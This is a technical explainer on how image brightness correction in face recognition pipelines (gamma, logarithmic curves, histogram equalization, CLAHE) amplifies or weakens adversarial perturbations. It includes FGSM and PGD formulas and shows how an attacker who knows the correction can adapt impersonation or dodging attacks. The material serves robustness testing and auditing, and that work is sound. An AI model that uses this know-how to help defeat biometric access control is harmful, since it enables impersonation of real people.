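# Image enhancement in face recognition and its effect on adversarial robustness

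## How a face recognition system processes a picture, and where brightness is corrected

Face recognition systems automatically compare pictures of faces to establish identity. In verification, a system compares two pictures to decide whether they show the same person, as a phone does when it checks its owner's face. In identification, it compares one picture with a database of enrolled people to find the best match. Engineers call the new picture the probe and the stored pictures the gallery. Both tasks need a neural network that turns each face into a list of numbers, and a rule for comparing those lists.

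Differences in lighting make faces harder to compare. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) lists lighting, pose, expression and occlusion among the things that make two pictures of one person look different. Some systems therefore brighten dark areas or raise contrast before they compare faces. A correction step (or enhancement step) is any non-linear change of brightness or contrast made before the picture reaches the recognition network.

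A correction step also changes any adversarial perturbation that an attacker has added to the picture. Such a perturbation is calculated to make a network give a wrong answer and is usually too faint for a person to notice. Correction can shrink or enlarge it, depending on where in the system the step comes and what it does to each pixel.

### From the camera to the decision

A camera sensor records raw light readings, and the camera's image signal processor (ISP) turns them into a viewable picture. During this conversion, the ISP applies a gamma curve and often tone mapping, both of which redistribute brightness. The picture's brightness has therefore already been corrected once before it reaches the recognition software.

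The stages after the camera are illustrated by a complete verification system that Mahmoudifar (2026) assembled from public components for the master's thesis *Security Evaluation of CNN-based Authentication System under Adversarial Attack*. Its face detector is MTCNN, a cascade of three small networks. The first proposes regions that might hold a face, the second refines them, and the third outputs a bounding box and the positions of landmarks such as the eyes, nose and corners of the mouth.

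Alignment uses those landmarks to bring every face into roughly the same position and scale. Even a gain in accuracy that is small in percentage points can matter. Kilany and Mahfouz report that FaceNet, an influential recognition network, reached 98.87% accuracy on the public test set Labeled Faces in the Wild with a fixed central crop, and 99.63% with added alignment.

The software then cuts out the face and resizes it, because a recognition network usually expects one input size. Mahmoudifar's crops measure 160 × 160 pixels, with a 14-pixel margin to keep the edges of the face. OpenVINO's model page for *face-recognition-resnet100-arcface-onnx* specifies 112 × 112 pixels for a network of the widely used ArcFace type. DeepFace, an open-source Python library, fills the spare area with black pixels to avoid distorting the face. Any later step that averages the whole crop will include those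 black pixels.

If the system corrects the brightness of the crop, it does so at about this stage, before pixel scaling. Scaling converts brightness values from the usual range of 0 to 255 to the range used in the network's training, often −1 to 1. The network then computes the embedding, a vector of numbers that represents the face. Mahmoudifar's network, InceptionResnetV1, outputs 512 numbers. None of them corresponds to a readable trait such as the width of the nose, and they are useful only as a whole vector.

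To compare two embeddings a and b, the system computes their cosine similarity:

s = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The score s ranges from −1 to 1 and is high when the two vectors point in nearly the same direction. The system accepts the pair as the same person if s is at least a threshold τ, and otherwise rejects it.

### False acceptance and false rejection

A genuine pair shows one person twice; an impostor pair shows two people. False acceptance means accepting an impostor pair, and false rejection means rejecting a genuine one. Each has a rate:

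false acceptance rate = accepted impostor pairs / all impostor pairs

false rejection rate = rejected genuine pairs / all genuine pairs

Raising the threshold lowers the false acceptance rate and raises the false rejection rate. Mahmoudifar chose τ ≈ 0.227, the value at which the two rates were equal on a validation set, and used it in every later test. On 3,789 face pairs of people not in the validation set, the false acceptance rate was 8.28% and the false rejection rate was 8.29%. This setting is lenient for a system that unlocks a door, since it accepts about one impostor pair in twelve without any attack. With the false acceptance rate held at 1%, the same system accepted 82.1% of genuine pairs.

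### Where brightness or contrast can change

There are three positions for a correction step, and a learned enhancer can occupy more than one of them.

| Place | What the step acts on | Perturbations that pass through it |
|---|---|---|
| Camera (ISP) | Sensor readings | Those present in the scene, such as light projected onto a face |
| Whole frame, before detection | The full picture, background included | Those in the scene and those in an uploaded file |
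| Face crop, before pixel scaling | The face and any padding | Those in the scene or the file, after cropping and resizing; also any added directly to the crop |
| Learned low-light enhancer | The frame or the crop | Depends on where the designer put it |

Brightness correction inside the camera is the easiest to overlook, because an operator who buys a camera may have no control over its tone mapping and no description of it. If an attacker submits a finished image file, the camera's image signal processor (ISP) does not alter the perturbation.

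Correcting the whole frame can help the detector find a face in the dark, but it also changes the detector's input and so can move the crop. If the correction adapts to the frame's overall brightness, a bright window behind the person will affect how the face is corrected. Correcting only the crop avoids most of these effects, but leaves the detector to work on an uncorrected picture.

A learned low-light enhancer is a neural network trained on examples to brighten dark pictures. Its effect on a pixel generally depends on the surrounding pixels and on the training data, so no short formula describes it. A tester has to measure the effect or differentiate through the network.

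A system that corrects probe pictures should also correct gallery pictures before computing their embeddings. Otherwise, every comparison is between a corrected picture and an uncorrected one. Mahmoudifar tested other preprocessing steps, such as JPEG recompression and blurring, by applying them to both pictures in each pair.

### Linear scaling and non-linear correction

Pixel scaling looks like a brightness change but behaves differently from a correction step. A fixed linear scaling has the form f(x) = ax + b, where x is the brightness of a pixel. If an attacker adds a change δ, the output moves by

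f(x + δ) − f(x) = aδ

at every brightness. To map 0–255 onto −1 to 1, a is 1/127.5. A perturbation of 8 brightness levels becomes about 0.063, and a difference of 80 levels between a cheek and an eyebrow becomes about 0.63. The face contrast was ten times the perturbation before scaling and is ten times the perturbation afterwards. Because the network learned on scaled pictures, the attacker gains and loses nothing.

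A non-linear correction turns a small change δ in a pixel's brightness into a change of approximately g(x)δ, where the gain g(x) is the slope of the correction at that point. A gain of 2 turns a change of 8 levels into 16, and a gain of 0.5 turns it into 4. A shadowed cheek and a lit forehead can have different gains in the same picture, so the correction can alter the pattern of the perturbation the attacker calculated. It scales the fine detail of the face in each area by the same gain, so it shifts the balance between areas of the picture but cannot simply filter out the attack and keep the face.

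Scaling by the statistics of each picture falls between the two. The software subtracts the picture's mean brightness and divides by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the brightness values spread. Every pixel in a picture has the same multiplier, apart from the perturbation's slight effect on the mean and standard deviation, but the multiplier varies from picture to picture. If a dim, flat picture has a standard deviation of 20 levels and a well-lit one has 60, a perturbation of 8 levels reaches the network as 0.40 in the dim picture and 0.13 in the well-lit one. This is still scaling, because the ratio of perturbation to face contrast in each picture does not change, but anyone who compares attacks on dark and bright pictures should record the scaling.

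### What open-source libraries do by default

The DeepFace README divides face recognition into five stages: detect, align, normalize, represent and verify. As of April 2026, DeepFace by default detects faces with OpenCV, aligns them, represents them with the VGG-Face network and compares them using cosine similarity. The README does not describe any correction of brightness or contrast.

The name of the "normalize" stage could mislead an auditor. In mafqoud's *preprocessing.py*, which appears to be a third-party copy of DeepFace's scaling code, the default option, "base", returns the picture without further normalization. Another option divides pixel values by 127.5 and subtracts 1. The VGGFace option subtracts the average values of that network's training data from the picture, which shifts brightness without changing the size of a perturbation. The "Facenet" option uses the mean and standard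 deviation of each picture. All of these operations are linear for a given picture.

Scaling can cause problems even without an attacker. In a GitHub discussion reposted by Lightrun, a DeepFace user tried six ways of preparing colour values for VGG-Face and could not find a satisfactory threshold with either cosine or Euclidean comparison. One user's report is weak evidence about the library, but it is a reason to check that a system scales pixels the way its network expects.

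Mahmoudifar's detector and network come from the facenet-pytorch library. In the library's quick start, the detection step returns a cropped and "prewhitened" face. "Prewhitened" could mean scaled by fixed values or by the statistics of each picture. Mahmoudifar reports network inputs between −1 and 1, which fits fixed scaling better.

None of this documentation describes a tone curve (a function that gives every pixel of the same input brightness the same output brightness) as part of the default path. The documentation also doesn't mention local correction, in which the change to a pixel depends on the pixels around it. If a system that uses these libraries corrects brightness, the correction most likely comes from the camera or from the people who built the system. A README is only an overview, so an auditor should still read the installed version's code and ask for the camera settings.

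### What an attacker wants and knows

Dodging means making a system fail to match a person with their own pictures, while impersonation means making it match a person with someone else. Kilany and Mahfouz call dodging "obfuscation". In verification, dodging causes a false rejection and impersonation causes a false acceptance, so impersonation is usually the greater worry for access control. Someone trying to evade a watch list would want dodging instead. The attack success rate is the share of attacked pictures on which the system gives the answer the attacker wants.

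Researchers usually limit a perturbation with a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), which is the largest change allowed to any pixel, often 8 on the scale of 0 to 255. The budget applies to the picture that the attacker changes, so a later brightness correction with a gain of 2 can turn a change of 8 into a change of 16 before the picture reaches the network.

A white-box attacker knows the network's structure and parameters, and so can compute exactly how each pixel affects the score. A black-box attacker, who lacks that access, can use a transfer attack, for example, computing a perturbation on a different network and hoping it also misleads the target.

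An attacker who knows the recognition network may not know the correction steps that come before it. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (Croft, Du and colleagues, 2025) studied attackers who knew the network but not the preprocessing. It varied the face detector and the resizing method, and left pixel normalization and alignment to future work. For brightness correction, an unaware attack leaves the target system's correction step out of its calculation, while an aware attack, also called an adaptive attack, includes it. A white-box attacker can be unaware in this sense, and published results on preprocessing often come from this situation.

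A digital attack alters pixel values in a file or data stream, while a physical attack alters the scene before the camera records it. Kilany and Mahfouz describe one physical method, ProjAttacker, which projects patterns onto a face. Mahmoudifar's attacks are digital and alter the aligned crop directly, after detection. They test the network and the threshold well, but they require access that few real attackers would have.

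### FGSM and PGD

Two standard attacks use the gradient of a chosen quantity L, which gives the direction and rate at which L changes as each pixel changes. The attacker tries to increase L, which can be the similarity s between the attacked picture and a fixed second picture for impersonation, or can be −s for dodging.

The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) takes a single step:

x_adv = clip(x + ε · sign(∇ₓL))

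Here x is the original picture, and the sign function gives only the direction of each pixel's change, brighter or darker. Every pixel with a non-zero gradient changes by the full budget, and clipping then keeps pixel values within the valid range.

Projected Gradient Descent (PGD) repeats smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ)))

The step size is α, and the projection Π brings each pixel back within ε of its original value if it has moved further. PGD then also clips pixel values to the valid range. It usually does more damage than FGSM because the best direction changes as the picture changes, and PGD recomputes it at each step.

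Mahmoudifar ran FGSM and PGD as white-box attacks on 200 genuine and 200 impostor pairs of faces, all of which the system had judged correctly. At ε = 0.010 on the scale of −1 to 1, FGSM flipped the decision on 39.5% of the genuine pairs and 72.0% of the impostor pairs, while PGD flipped 49.5% and 82.5%. That ε is about 1.3 levels on the scale of 0 to 255, far below the usual 8.

These figures may understate the attack's strength in some ways and overstate it in others. PGD took seven steps of ε/7, which add up to exactly ε, so a pixel could change by the full ε only if its gradient kept the same sign throughout. A longer search with larger steps would probably change the decision on more pairs. The threshold was lenient, and a stricter one would make impersonation harder and dodging easier for the same perturbation. The smallest budget in the thesis, 0.002, is a quarter of one brightness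 level, so rounding to whole levels in an ordinary 8-bit file would erase it.

### A perturbation at the threshold

A small change in the similarity score can make the system accept an impostor. In an invented example, two pictures of different people have a similarity of 0.12, below the threshold of 0.227, so the system rejects the pair. An attacker then adds a perturbation that raises the score from 0.12 to 0.30, and the system accepts the pair.

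Suppose the system now applies a correction step that the attacker did not include, with a gain of 0.5 in the areas that matter. If the rise in similarity scales with the gain and the clean score stays at 0.12, the attack adds only 0.09, and the system rejects the pair again at 0.21. A higher gain can help the attacker. A weaker perturbation that adds 0.07 without correction fails at 0.19, but with a gain of 2 it adds 0.14, and the system accepts the pair at 0.26.

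The same arithmetic applies to dodging, where the perturbation lowers the score of a genuine pair. If it lowers the score from 0.40 to 0.20, the system rejects the right person. Halving that effect leaves the score at 0.30, which the system accepts. Real networks do not respond in strict proportion, and a real correction also changes the clean score. The gain is easier to determine, because for a tone curve it follows directly from the formula.

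## Tone curves that treat every pixel alike

Gamma correction, the logarithmic curve and global histogram equalization are tone curves that engineers have used to reduce the effect of uneven lighting on face recognition. *Mobile Computational Photography* (2021), an overview of how phone cameras process pictures, calls a tone curve a global tone map because it applies regardless of a pixel's position.

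The formulas are simplest when brightness x runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), which makes one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255 equal to 1/255.

### Gamma correction

Gamma correction raises each brightness value to a power:

g(x) = x^γ

Black stays at 0 and white at 1. An exponent γ below 1 brightens the values in between, and one above 1 darkens them.

Suppose a lamp to one side of a person gives pixel values of 0.64 on one cheek and 0.16 on the other, a ratio of four to one. Setting γ = 0.5 takes the square root of each value, so the cheeks become 0.8 and 0.4, a ratio of two to one. The two sides of the face now look more alike, and so do two pictures of the same person lit from different sides.

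Some systems choose the exponent separately for each picture. *Automatic Face Recognition from Video* (2015) describes gamma intensity correction, in which the software picks the exponent that brings the picture closest to a reference face. A dim probe might get γ = 0.5 and a well-lit gallery picture γ = 0.9. An auditor of such a system needs to know the range of exponents it can choose.

Gamma correction brightens a shadow and a dark facial feature alike if their pixels are equally bright. If a shadowed cheek and a well-lit eyebrow both have brightness 0.16, both come out at 0.4. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Illumination Normalization via Merging Locally Enhanced Textures for Robust Face Recognition*, say that tone curves bring out detail in shadow but cannot really remove side lighting. They compared eight corrections on CMU PIE, a set of face pictures taken under 43 lighting conditions.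 With principal component analysis, an older recognition method that uses no neural network, gamma intensity correction gave the lowest recognition rate, 66.5%. CLAHE, which adapts to each part of the picture, gave 90.7%. These figures warrant some caution because the paper reports identical results for four recognition methods on a second database, which looks like a copying error.

### Gain is the slope of the curve

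If an attacker changes a pixel's brightness from x to x + δ, the corrected brightness changes by g(x + δ) − g(x). For a smooth curve, a Taylor expansion gives

g(x + δ) = g(x) + g′(x)δ + ½g″(x)δ² + …

where g′ is the slope of the curve and g″ is the rate at which the slope changes. When δ is small, the terms with δ² and higher powers are much smaller than the term with δ. Dropping them leaves the first-order rule:

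g(x + δ) − g(x) ≈ g′(x)δ

The correction multiplies the perturbation by the slope g′(x), which is the gain.

Fernández-Menduiña, Pérez-González and Masciopinto (2022), in *PRNU Emphasis*, applied the same rule to another faint pattern, the fixed one that manufacturing flaws in a sensor leave in every picture a camera takes. They used ten pictures per camera to estimate how strongly each camera's tone curve scales this pattern. Using these estimates to match pictures to 15 cameras raised the rate of correct matches by 4.93% on average, compared with assuming a gamma curve. The experiment involved neither faces nor attacks, but the estimated camera curves differed from gamma curves, so a tester who assumes a textbook gamma for a camera may calculate the wrong gain.

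For gamma correction, the gain is

g′(x) = γx^(γ−1)

With γ = 0.5, the gain is 0.5/√x, which is above 1 for pixels darker than 0.25 and below 1 for brighter ones. A stronger correction has a higher gain in deep shadow, but its gain exceeds 1 over a narrower range. With γ = 0.2, that range includes only pixels darker than about 0.13.

### A perturbation of 8 levels under γ = 0.5

An attacker with the usual budget of 8 levels can raise or lower any pixel by up to 8/255, or about 0.031. The table shows the effect on a dark, a medium and a bright pixel after gamma correction with γ = 0.5.

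| Original brightness | Gain | First-order estimate for +8 | Exact change for +8 | Exact change for −8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 (about level 10) | 2.5 | +20 | +17.1 | −27.3 |
| 0.25 (about level 64) | 1 | +8 | +7.8 | −8.3 |
| 0.81 (about level 207) | 0.56 | +4.4 | +4.4 | −4.5 |

The first-order rule works well for the medium and bright pixels but fails for the dark one, where it predicts a change of 20 levels in either direction. Before the attack, the dark pixel's corrected brightness is √0.04 = 0.2. Raising the pixel by 8 levels gives √0.0714 = 0.267, a rise of about 17 levels, while lowering it by 8 gives √0.0086 = 0.093, a fall of about 27. The curve gets steeper towards black, so darkening the pixel has a larger effect than brightening it by the same amount.

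A tester can predict where the rule will fail by comparing the first term that it drops with the term that it keeps. For gamma correction, their ratio is

|1 − γ| · |δ| / (2x)

The ratio is about 20% for the dark pixel, 3% for the medium one and 1% for the bright one. When the ratio is above a few per cent, it is safer to correct the clean and attacked pixels separately and then subtract the results.

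The unequal response also changes the average brightness of dark areas. Suppose an attack raises half the pixels in a shadow of brightness 0.04 by 8 levels and lowers the other half by 8. The shadow's average brightness is unchanged before correction, but after correction it is about 5 levels darker than it would be without the attack. *NeRF in the Dark* (2021), a paper on building three-dimensional scenes from raw camera pictures, describes the same effect on sensor noise, which averages zero in the raw picture but not after a non-linear tone curve.

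### The logarithmic curve

A logarithmic curve also brightens shadows and compresses highlights, but it can be much steeper than gamma correction near black. For a pixel at level I on the scale of 0 to 255, one version is

output level = 255 · log₂(1 + I) / 8

The 1 inside the logarithm avoids taking the logarithm of zero. Dividing by 8, which is log₂ 256, keeps white at 255. The gain is

255 / (8 · ln 2 · (1 + I)) ≈ 46 / (1 + I)

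The gain of this curve falls from 46 at black to 0.18 at white. It is 4.1, 0.71 and 0.22 for the dark, medium and bright pixels in the table. Raising the dark pixel by 8 levels raises the output by about 25 levels, and lowering it by 8 lowers the output by about 58. On a side-lit face, this curve brings out much more detail in the shadowed half than γ = 0.5 does, but it also amplifies any noise or perturbation there more.

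The constant inside the logarithm controls how steep the curve is near black. *NeRF in the Dark* adds 0.001 to brightness values before taking the logarithm, so the slope at black is about 1,000 times the slope at white, compared with 256 times in the version above.

An auditor also needs to know the brightness scale. In *PIE*, a paper on brightening dark pictures, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2024) write the curve as m · log₂(1 + I), where m is a constant. If I runs from 0 to 1 and m is 1, the correction is mild, because the gain falls only from 1.44 at black to 0.72 at white. A specification that gives log₂(1 + I) without the scale could therefore mean either a very strong correction or a weak one.

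Zheng and colleagues preferred the logarithmic curve to gamma correction for faces. On Extended Yale B, a set of face pictures taken under controlled lighting, they measured recognition rates of 90.6% with log₂(I + 1), 90.1% with the natural logarithm and 89.6% with γ = 0.2. These results are a weak guide for a modern system. The recognition method they used, local binary pattern histograms, records which of two neighbouring pixels is brighter, and a rising tone curve never changes that order. The two logarithms also differ only by a constant factor. The small differences in the results therefore probably come from rounding or other software details. A neural network also responds to the size of brightness differences, so the choice of curve can affect it more.

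### Global histogram equalization

A histogram counts how many pixels in a picture have each brightness level. Global histogram equalization replaces each pixel's brightness with the share of pixels that are no brighter than it:

g(x) = (number of pixels with brightness x or less) / (number of pixels in the picture)

A pixel of median brightness comes out near 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale. On a dim face, where most pixels fall into a few dark levels, the mapping spreads those levels over much more of the scale.

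The curve is steepest where the pixels are most crowded. Moving up by one level takes the output past all the pixels at that level, so the gain is the height of the histogram relative to a flat one:

gain = (share of pixels at this level) / (1/256)

In a hypothetical dim face crop, half the pixels fall in the darkest 32 of 256 levels. A flat histogram would have one eighth of them there, so histogram equalization applies an average gain of 4 in this range. The next 96 levels hold 40% of the pixels and get an average gain of about 1.07, while the brightest 128 hold the remaining 10% and get 0.2. An 8-level change to one pixel therefore becomes about 32 levels in the dark range and 1.6 in the bright range.

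The average gain over all the pixels in this crop is about 2.4. The average is never below 1, because equalization applies its highest gains at the most common brightness levels, and it equals 1 only if the histogram is already flat. Liang and colleagues note that equalization can overexpose or underexpose parts of a picture and intensify noise. CLAHE computes separate curves for different parts of the picture and limits their gain.

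Equalization applies a tone curve calculated from the picture itself, so an attack can change the curve. If an attacker raises every pixel by 8 levels and none reaches white, the pixels keep their ranking and the equalized picture doesn't change, even where the gain was 4. An attack that raises some pixels and lowers others can spread a crowded part of the histogram over more levels, which lowers the gain there. The gain formula is accurate when only a few pixels change. For an attack on the whole face, a tester should equalize the clean and attacked pictures separately and compare the results.

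The gain also depends on which pixels the software counts. Suppose it equalizes the whole frame instead of the crop, the face fills a quarter of the frame, and the background has no pixels as dark as the face's shadows. The share of pixels at those dark levels is then a quarter of what it was in the crop, so a gain of 4 falls to 1. Black padding around a crop can have a similar effect, although some versions of equalization ignore pure black padding because they subtract the count at the darkest level.

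Some newer corrections learn to choose a curve. In *GC-ART*, Huang and Huang (2026) trained a small network to predict a tone curve from a picture's histograms before another network classifies the picture. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, this raised accuracy on pictures with altered contrast from 46.27% to 48.45%. The contrast gain is still the slope of the curve, but it varies from picture to picture, as in equalization.

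### The gain also applies to the face

In any one area, a tone curve scales facial detail and the perturbation by nearly the same factor. If two neighbouring points in a shadow have values of 0.04 and 0.05, the facial detail is the difference between them, which is about 2.6 levels before correction with γ = 0.5 and 6 levels after. A perturbation of one level at the darker point grows to about 2.4 levels. The detail is therefore about 2.6 times as large as the perturbation before correction and about 2.5 times as large afterwards.

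The balance between dark and bright regions changes much more. An attack that raises every pixel by 8 levels becomes about four times as strong in the dark pixel of the earlier table as in the bright one. Facial detail also becomes stronger in dark regions relative to bright ones, so the comparison of two faces may depend more on the shadowed areas. This helps the attacker if the network is easy to mislead there, but it hinders an attack that relied on the well-lit areas.

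Tone curves can also change the balance between colours. *Mobile Computational Photography* notes that a camera can apply one curve to every colour channel or use a separate curve for each. Suppose a patch of skin has red, green and blue values of 0.64, 0.36 and 0.25. If the software applies γ = 0.5 to each channel, the gains are 0.63, 0.83 and 1, so a perturbation that was equally strong in all three channels becomes strongest in blue.

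### Clipping and rounding can erase a change

Software clips brightness values that fall outside the valid range. If an attacker tries to raise a pixel from level 252 by 8, the pixel stops at 255, a change of only 3. Clipping helps less with dark pixels. An attacker who tries to lower a pixel from level 5 by 8 achieves a change of only 5, but a tone curve with γ = 0.5 turns those 5 levels into 36.

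A correction can also push values out of range. Liang and colleagues deliberately overexposed some training pictures with the formula 40 · log₂(1 + I). If I runs from 0 to 255, every pixel at level 82 or above becomes white, and the gain there is zero. Raising a pixel from level 84 to 92 therefore has no effect, but lowering it from 84 to 76 takes it out of the clipped range and changes the output by about 4 levels. Clipping completely erases a change only if the pixel is in the clipped range both before and after the attack, and it also erases facial detail in that range.

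Rounding to whole levels can erase small changes in bright areas. With γ = 0.5, levels 200 and 201 both become 226. From level 64 upwards, 192 input levels share 128 output levels, so about a third of all one-level differences disappear. In dark areas, the curve enlarges small changes, so level 0 stays at 0 but level 1 becomes 16. Rounding is a poor defence against attacks with the usual budget of 8 levels, because a change of that size still comes out as about 4 levels near white. If the software stores the corrected picture as floating-point numbers, even the smallest changes survive.

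Rounding also makes it harder to combine corrections mathematically. In exact arithmetic, applying gamma corrections with exponents γ and β in succession is the same as applying one with exponent γβ. *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations* (Muravev and Petiushko, 2021) found that converting the corrected picture to 8 bits per colour introduces an error usually too large to ignore. In one setting on CIFAR-10, the paper's estimate of this error works out at about 0.8 levels per colour value.

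A physical attack may pass through both a camera's tone curve and a later correction. The gains of the two curves multiply. But if the camera saves an 8-bit file in between, a tester should apply the curves in order and include the rounding.

### What the gains do to an attack on a score

A correction can weaken, strengthen or reverse an attack, depending on how the network uses each pixel. A simple score with three pixels is enough to show this:

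s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the network's responses to the dark, medium and bright pixels from the earlier table. The attacker wants to raise the score and can change each pixel by up to ε. If all the weights are positive, the best attack raises every pixel by ε.

With weights 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the attack raises the score by 1.5ε when there is no correction. Now suppose the system corrects the picture with γ = 0.5 and the network applies the same weights to the corrected pixels. The attack's effect becomes

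0.2 × 2.5ε + 0.5 × 1ε + 0.8 × 0.56ε ≈ 1.45ε

The higher gain on the dark pixel almost makes up for the lower gain on the bright one. With weights 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the attack again raises the score by 1.5ε without correction, but with correction it raises it by

0.8 × 2.5ε + 0.5 × 1ε + 0.2 × 0.56ε ≈ 2.61ε

In both cases, an attacker who knew about the correction would make exactly the same changes as one who didn't, so keeping it secret would not protect the system. A rising curve has no negative gains, so on its own it cannot turn a change that helps the attack into one that hurts it.

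The outcome is different if the network responds to the corrected dark pixel in the opposite direction. This can happen because a neural network's response to a pixel depends on the picture it receives, and the correction changes that picture. Suppose the weights without correction are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, but the weight on the corrected dark pixel is −0.8. An unaware attack still raises the dark pixel, and its effect is

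−0.8 × 2.5ε + 0.5 × 1ε + 0.2 × 0.56ε ≈ −1.39ε

The attack now lowers the score. An aware attacker would lower the dark pixel instead and recover the full 2.61ε.

With a budget of 8 levels, the exact effects differ from these estimates because the dark pixel does not follow the first-order rule. Without correction, the attack raises the score by 12 levels in every case.

| Weights on the corrected pixels | Attack | Effect estimated from the gains | Exact effect for ε = 8 levels |
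|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | Raise all three pixels | 1.45ε, or 11.6 levels | 10.8 levels |
| 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 | Raise all three pixels | 2.61ε, or 20.9 levels | 18.5 levels |
| −0.8, 0.5, 0.2 | Unaware: raise all three pixels | −1.39ε, or −11.1 levels | −8.9 levels |
| −0.8, 0.5, 0.2 | Aware: lower the dark pixel, raise the others | 2.61ε, or 20.9 levels | 26.6 levels |

The aware attack does better than its estimate because it moves the dark pixel towards black, where the curve is steepest. The attacker finds the direction for each pixel by multiplying the gain by the network's gradient at the corrected picture. For a known gamma or logarithmic curve, this adds one multiplication per pixel to an ordinary FGSM or PGD attack.

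## Corrections that depend on the surrounding pixels

With a tone curve, an attacker needs only one gain per pixel. With a local correction, a change to one pixel can also alter the output at its neighbours, so the first-order rule gets a term for every pixel nearby:

change in output at pixel i ≈ Jᵢ₁δ₁ + Jᵢ₂δ₂ + Jᵢ₃δ₃ + …

Here δⱼ is the attacker's change to pixel j, and Jᵢⱼ is the rate at which the output at pixel i changes with δⱼ. Jᵢᵢ is the gain for a change to pixel i alone. Any one neighbour usually has little effect, but an attack changes thousands of pixels, and the combined effect of the neighbours can cancel the gain completely. A tester therefore needs to know the pattern of a perturbation as well as its size.

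### Adaptive histogram equalization

Adaptive histogram equalization equalizes each part of a picture separately. The original form sets each pixel's output by its brightness rank within a surrounding square. Most software saves time by dividing the picture into a grid of tiles and calculating one curve per tile.

Adaptive histogram equalization brings out detail in a shadowed cheek even if the rest of the face is bright, but it also amplifies whatever else is there. Pizer, Amburn and colleagues, in *Adaptive histogram equalization and its variations*, say its two main problems are that it is slow and that it over-enhances noise in fairly uniform regions, which in a face include smooth skin.

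Suppose a tile covers a cheek whose pixels are spread evenly over 10 of the 256 brightness levels. Each of those levels holds 10% of the pixels, so the gain is

0.10 / (1/256) ≈ 26

If an attacker adds 8 to one pixel at the lowest of the ten levels, its output level jumps from about 26 to about 230.

An attack on the whole tile has a lower gain, because the perturbation itself widens the histogram. Suppose the attacker raises a random half of the pixels by 8 levels and lowers the other half by 8. The pixels now occupy 20 levels with 5% in each, so the gain at those levels halves to about 13. Six empty levels, where the gain is zero, separate the raised pixels from the lowered ones. Two pixels that started at the same level can now be 16 levels apart, and equalization increases that difference to 128 levels, a gain of 8 on the perturbation.

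The perturbation also weakens the cheek's own detail. In the clean picture, the correction turns a one-level difference between neighbouring pixels into a difference of about 26 levels. If the attacker raises both pixels, the difference is only 13 levels, because the perturbation takes up part of the output range.

### How CLAHE limits the gain

Contrast-limited adaptive histogram equalization (CLAHE) caps the histogram before turning it into a curve. The usual tile-based version works as follows:

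1. Count how many pixels in each tile have each brightness level.
2. Cut every count that exceeds the clip limit down to that limit.
3. Spread the removed pixels equally over all 256 levels.
4. Add up the counts from black to white to get the tile's curve.
5. For each pixel, blend the outputs of the curves of the four nearest tiles.

*A Multiprocessor Adaptive Histogram Equalization Machine* (Austin and Pizer, 1987) describes steps 2 to 4 in terms of rank. After clipping and redistribution, the pixel's rank is a fraction r between 0 and 1, and the output is i₁ + r(i₂ − i₁), where i₁ and i₂ are the ends of the output scale.

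The cap works because a curve's slope at a level is proportional to the number of pixels there. Let a tile have N pixels, and let the clip limit C allow at most C · N/256 of them at any level. Each pixel adds 255/N to the curve, so before redistribution

gain ≤ (C · N/256) · (255/N) ≈ C

Redistribution then adds an equal share of the removed pixels to every level. Fewer than N pixels were removed, so this adds less than 1 to the gain. The final gain therefore stays below C + 1, apart from rounding.

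With a clip limit of 3, each of the ten cheek levels keeps 3/256 of the tile's pixels, or about 1.2%. The removed pixels make up 88% of the tile and add 0.88 to the gain at every level, which brings it to 3.9 at the ten cheek levels and 0.88 at all others.

| Cheek tile | Gain on skin detail, clean | Gain on skin detail, under attack | Gain on the perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clip limit | 26 | 13 | 8 |
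| Clip limit of 3 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 2.6 |

The clip limit also reduces the cheek's influence relative to the rest of the face. In a tile around an eye, where the pixels might be spread evenly over 128 levels, the gain is 2 with or without the limit. Without the limit, a change to a single cheek pixel is amplified 13 times as much as the same change near the eye. The limit reduces this to about twice as much.

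Blending avoids visible seams between tiles. If a and b are a pixel's horizontal and vertical distances from the centre of the upper-left of the four tiles, as fractions of the spacing between centres, the output is

(1 − a)(1 − b)T₁(x) + a(1 − b)T₂(x) + (1 − a)bT₃(x) + abT₄(x)

where T₁ to T₄ are the curves of the upper-left, upper-right, lower-left and lower-right tiles. With fixed curves, the gain is the same weighted average of their slopes. A pixel halfway between a cheek tile with a gain of 3.9 and a hair tile with a gain of 0.9 gets 2.4. Blending also carries the effect of an attack across tile borders, because a perturbation that alters one tile's curve changes the output up to half a tile beyond its edge.

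### What a clip limit means in practice

Mbed's *gr-peach-opencv-project* contains an older copy of the CLAHE code from OpenCV, a widely used image-processing library. The code multiplies the clip limit by N/256, rounds down and allows at least one pixel per level, so OpenCV's clip limit is roughly a limit on the gain.

The default clip limit of 40 is so high that clipping begins only when a single brightness level holds more than 40/256 of a tile's pixels, or about 16%. The cheek in the example has 10% at each level, so the default leaves its gain at 26. Common settings elsewhere limit the gain to about 3 or 4. If a method is specified only as "CLAHE, default settings", its equalization may be almost unlimited.

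Rounding down also matters on small face crops. The default grid has 8 × 8 tiles, so each tile of a 112 × 112 pixel crop is 14 × 14, or 196 pixels. With a clip limit of 2, the calculation gives 1.53 pixels per level, which the code rounds down to 1. Every positive limit up to about 2.6 gives the same result on this crop.

Redistribution is uneven as well. A tile of 196 pixels has too few to add one to each of 256 levels, so the code adds one per level from black upwards until it runs out. In the cheek tile, clipping removes about 186 pixels, which go to levels 0 to 185. The cheek's gain is 2.6 if it lies within that range, but only 1.3 if it spans levels 200 to 209. On a small crop, the same clip limit of 2 therefore gives dark skin a higher gain than light skin.

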